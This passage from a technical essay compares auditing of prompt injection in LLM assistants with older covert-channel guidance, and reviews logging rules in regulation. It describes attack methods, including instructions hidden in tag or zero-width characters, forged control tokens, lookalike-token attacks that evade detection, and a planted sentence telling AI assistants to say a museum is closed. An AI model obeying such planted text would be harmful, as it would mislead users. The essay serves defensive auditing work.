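Ordinary request logs are weakest at identifying where text came from. They show who made a request, which in the museum example is the visitor. The text that caused the problem may have come from the tourism site, which has no account and never contacted the museum's server. Unless the log includes a source for each passage, the site's text would be recorded as the visitor's.

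Prompts are easier to audit than covert channels in one respect. Gligor notes that auditors generally cannot discover what a covert channel leaked, because the sender can encrypt the data first. The model must be able to interpret an injected instruction, so an auditor with the same identifiers usually can too.

The 1993 guide treats auditing mainly as a deterrent, since users who know that the system will detect misuse may not attempt it. It adds that the 1985 standard required systems to have the ability to audit but didn't require anyone to use it, which weakens the deterrent. Deterrence is even weaker when an attack comes from a stranger's web page, because the operator usually can't punish the author. For prompts, auditing is mainly useful for stopping an attack before the model runs and explaining it afterwards.

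### Limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second

Since removing every covert channel would have made computers too slow or too expensive, the US government suggested limits on how fast a channel could be. According to *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a rate above 100 bits per second is high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. The guideline considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and recommends that systems be able to audit any channel that can exceed 0.1 bits per second.

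Gligor bases a policy on these figures. Developers should eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where they can, slow the remaining ones to 1 bit per second or less where possible, and audit any that are still faster than 0.1. They can ignore channels slower than that. He then criticises the numbers, which he says do not follow from any specific policy. The harm a channel does depends on how the computer is used, which its designers may not know. Two of his examples show that sensible limits can differ widely.

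| | Satellite images of crops | Encryption keys |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Up to 10,000 images of about 2.1 million bits each | One 64-bit key per eight-hour session |
| Speed of the channel | 10,000 bits per second | 0.1 bits per second |
| Time to leak one item | About 200 seconds | Under 11 minutes |
| Gligor's judgement | Negligible threat | Too fast |

The fast channel leaks less than 0.2% of the images in an hour, and anyone who used it for longer would probably get caught. The slow channel takes only 64 ÷ 0.1 = 640 seconds to leak a key that stays valid for most of the day. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for the keys, at which leaking one takes nearly nine hours. The rates he accepts for images and keys differ by a factor of five million.

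Speed is only one of the properties that matter. Gligor lists noise, how easily someone can exploit the channel, whether an audit can detect it, and whether an attacker can combine it with others. In *Covert Channels*, a US Naval Research Laboratory paper, Moskowitz and Kang likewise argue that capacity alone is not enough to measure a channel's danger.

Current US security guidance still includes this approach. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces a federal security control under which organisations search for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. None of the default sets of controls includes it, not even the set for high-impact systems, so organisations have to choose it themselves.

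### Capacity limits applied to prompts

A web page reaches the model all at once, so the nearest equivalent to a limit in bits per second is a limit on how many suspicious characters or tokens the page may contain. This works for some attacks because hidden text takes up room. For example, a 200-character instruction needs 200 tag characters. The table gives the size of several attacks and an upper bound on the information each can carry, assuming 95 printable characters and Qwen's 26 added tokens.

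| Outside text | What it adds to the page | Information, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 200-character instruction in tag characters | 200 invisible characters | 200 × log₂ 95 ≈ 1,314 bits |
| The same instruction in an eight-bit code of two zero-width characters | 1,600 invisible characters | 1,314 bits |
| The same instruction in plain words | 200 visible characters | 1,314 bits |
| A forged system message's markers | Four control tokens | 4 × log₂ 26 ≈ 19 bits |
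| One false message boundary | One control token | log₂ 26 ≈ 5 bits |

A threshold on consecutive tag characters, like the one in Rehberger's scanner, easily catches the first attack. Attackers can evade it by splitting the hidden sentence into shorter runs with visible text between them, though this may make the sentence harder for a model to read. Splitting the sentence is much like the technique Gligor warned about, in which attackers combine several slow covert channels into a faster one.

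A limit on the number of tag characters in the whole page would catch the split sentence, but it could also flag a fixture list with 20 Welsh flags. Allowing the exact flag sequences and reporting any other tag character works better than a threshold.

The only useful limit on control tokens is zero, since a single one can mark a false boundary. Their effect depends on the meaning the model has learned for them much more than on how much information they carry. They resemble Gligor's encryption keys, which are only a few bits long but can do a lot of damage if leaked.

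Capacity is not a useful measure for the plain-language instruction. The instruction carries as much information as the hidden version, but so does any other sentence of the same length, and the application fetched the page to read its sentences.

An audit also has less time available. Gligor doubted that auditors examining records afterwards would catch a channel that needs only 11 minutes. A prompt injection can succeed in the first reply after the model reads the page, so a check meant to prevent harm has to finish before the model runs. Searching the sequence for control tokens is fast enough for that, but having a person carefully review every page would be too slow.

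### The case for a narrow audit

A narrow audit covers control tokens and invisible characters. Its advantage is that software can decide every case by a fixed rule. For control tokens, this nearly meets Gligor's requirements of certain detection and few false alarms, provided the check covers every path by which input reaches the model.

An alarm triggered by a harmless quotation still indicates a software fault. For example, a tutorial may contain the written form of a message-end marker, which the tokenizer should not turn into the real token. Once the operator fixes this by encoding outside text separately, quoted markers stop causing alarms, and any later alarm suggests that an update has brought the fault back.

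Software can find invisible characters exactly, but their presence doesn't prove an attack, as the false alarms from flag emojis showed. Microsoft still considers tag characters outside flag sequences a strong sign of something unusual, because ordinary mail hardly ever contains them. But an alarm for every zero-width joiner would be useless on an Indian news site, where the character appears in ordinary text.

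The records can be small and reveal little, since they don't need to include what the visitor asked. For each request, the operator needs to record only the positions and sources of the control tokens and suspicious characters, and the hashes of the software.

The main weakness of an audit that checks only for control tokens is that it misses lookalike markers, which contain none. Attackers can search for lookalikes that work. The adaptive attack that recovered most of its success on Llama-3.1-8B used ordinary tokens whose vectors lie close to those of the real markers, so this kind of audit would have missed it.

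### The case for a broad audit

A broad audit covers all text that could influence the model. Many successful injections contain neither control tokens nor invisible characters, so only a broad audit can find them. Reviewers can also use it to explain failures that nobody had thought to check for. For example, they need to read the earlier turns to understand an injection that takes effect in a later one.

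No fixed rule separates an injection from ordinary prose. Web pages often contain instructions, such as "book before you travel" or "show your ticket at the door", and a visitor may want the assistant to act on them. The operator therefore has to rely on a detector or a human reader, and both make mistakes.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages a day, ten of which contain injections, and a detector catches 95% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. Each day, the detector raises nine or ten correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is correct. If the operator blocks every flagged page, the agent loses about 100 clean pages a day, and if a person reviews them instead, they have more than 100 pages to check.

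Storage is a smaller problem, provided the log avoids repetition. An identifier usually takes four bytes, about as much as the English text it stands for, so storing both roughly doubles the size of the log. Agents add to this by resending the whole conversation at every step. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 before each of its next 49 calls sends almost three million tokens, or about 12 megabytes of identifiers. The conversation contains only 108,000 tokens, or less than half a megabyte. The log can store just the new part of each request with a hash of the part before it, but it must store a full copy whenever the earlier part has changed.

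Privacy is the most serious problem with keeping a full record, which contains everything users typed and the emails and documents their agents opened. Storing only the token identifiers does not help, because anyone with the public tokenizer can turn them back into text. Hashing messages can give some protection, but an outsider can guess a short message and check whether its hash matches.

Organisations have resolved this conflict in opposite ways. *LLM logging*, a guide the software company GitLab wrote for its own developers, forbids logging user inputs or complete prompts that contain user data without explicit permission. A separate setting controls the logging of sensitive data. The standard for AI systems from HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, requires logs to include the model's exact input and output, along with the time, the user's account, the origin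 of the request and the model version. A company that followed both would need explicit permission to log its users' prompts.

Operators can avoid much of the conflict by separating what they record from what they act on. Software can run the narrow checks on every request, block anything that fails, and keep the small record for a long time. Operators can keep the full record in a restricted store for a shorter period, where investigators can open it after an incident. This approach makes no attempt to stop plain-language injections automatically, so operators still need to limit what the agent may do. It also still collects private text, and even a short retention period may be too long for some services, such as a medical chat.

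### One page under both scopes

Suppose the tourism page in the museum example now has three additions. A Welsh flag marks a link to the Welsh version. A note for web developers includes the written form of Qwen's message-end marker. At the bottom is a plain-English request for any AI assistant reading the page to tell visitors that the museum is closed and to recommend the site's own tour. The museum uses the default tokenizer.

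The records show what happens to the three additions at each stage:

1. **Original bytes.** The flag takes up 28 bytes, four for each of its seven code points. The quoted marker and the sentence are ordinary visible characters.
2. **Filtered text.** The filter recognises the exact sequence for the Welsh flag and leaves the page unchanged.
3. **Rendered prompt.** The message-end marker appears five times. Four copies come from the template and one from the page, but they look identical.
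4. **Final identifiers.** The number 151645 also appears five times.
5. **Sources.** The fourth of these tokens is inside the text from the tourism site.
6. **Hashes.** The template and tokenizer match the approved files, so nobody has tampered with them. The fault lies in the default setting.

If the log had held only the rendered prompt, the audit would have stopped at the third step, because the five markers looked identical and the auditor couldn't have told how many were control tokens. The next table shows the result of each addition to the log.

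| Part of the page | Narrow audit | Broad audit |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh flag | No alarm, because it is an allowed sequence | No alarm |
| Quoted marker, default tokenizer | Certain alarm | Certain alarm, with the surrounding text on record |
| Quoted marker, separate encoding | No alarm | Possible false alarm from a detector |
| Plain-language instruction | Missed | On record, with an alarm only if a detector or reader recognises it |

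The narrow audit conclusively identifies the quoted marker, whose author meant no harm, but misses the only deliberate attack on the page. The alarm is still useful because someone else may use the same marker maliciously. If auditors store only the narrow record, they cannot later show that the page contained the instruction unless the site kept the old version.

Suppose the assistant then tells a visitor that the museum is closed. The museum can use the broad record to find the sentence, its web address and the time of retrieval, but the record does not prove that the sentence caused the answer. To test that, the museum can run the recorded prompt many times with the sentence and many times without it. One run of each version would prove little, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

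### What official guidance requires

The most prominent legal rule on logging is Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The 1985 standard similarly asked for the ability to audit. The Act goes further by requiring providers to keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. An ordinary museum assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

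The rule does not apply yet. According to an annotated copy of *Article 12*, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The EU postponed the high-risk obligations in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

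The Act also gives no specific guidance on which data to log, according to *Record-keeping*, a technical guide to complying with it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, for which the log must include the input data that led to a match (VDE, *EU AI Act*, 2025).

Two draft standards are supposed to supply the details. VDE, a German engineering association, summarises the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which covers when a system should log, what an entry should contain and who may read it. Entries include error codes, times, component names and, where privacy permits, user identities. The draft sets no fixed format, so a provider could add token identifiers and source labels, but VDE mentions neither. VDE also says that logs need not be kept indefinitely, and that only those needed for legal or regulatory purposes belong in long-term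 storage.

The European draft standard, prEN 18229-1, applies to every sector (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*), so it is less likely to contain detailed rules for language model prompts. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had reached public comment.

HITRUST's requirement comes closer to an input audit because it covers the exact input. Its examples are the prompt and the API call, and a company could meet the requirement by recording either as text. It lists the model version but not the token IDs, template version or tokenizer version. It also covers the source of the request (the visitor, in the museum example) but not the source of each passage in the prompt.

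There is even less guidance on control tokens. MITRE's *Special Character Sets* lists discovering a model's delimiters and special characters as an attack technique. The entry belongs to a catalogue meant to connect attacks with defences, but it does not yet link this technique to anything a defender could monitor.

The US standards agency NIST is adapting its general security controls to AI. It renamed the project in October 2026, after a presidential order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes separate guidance for language model assistants and for agents, but the only outline it offers is for predictive AI, such as systems that score or classify. That outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), lists the volume on generative AI third in the series and the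 one on agents fifth. NIST plans to complete all the volumes in 2027.
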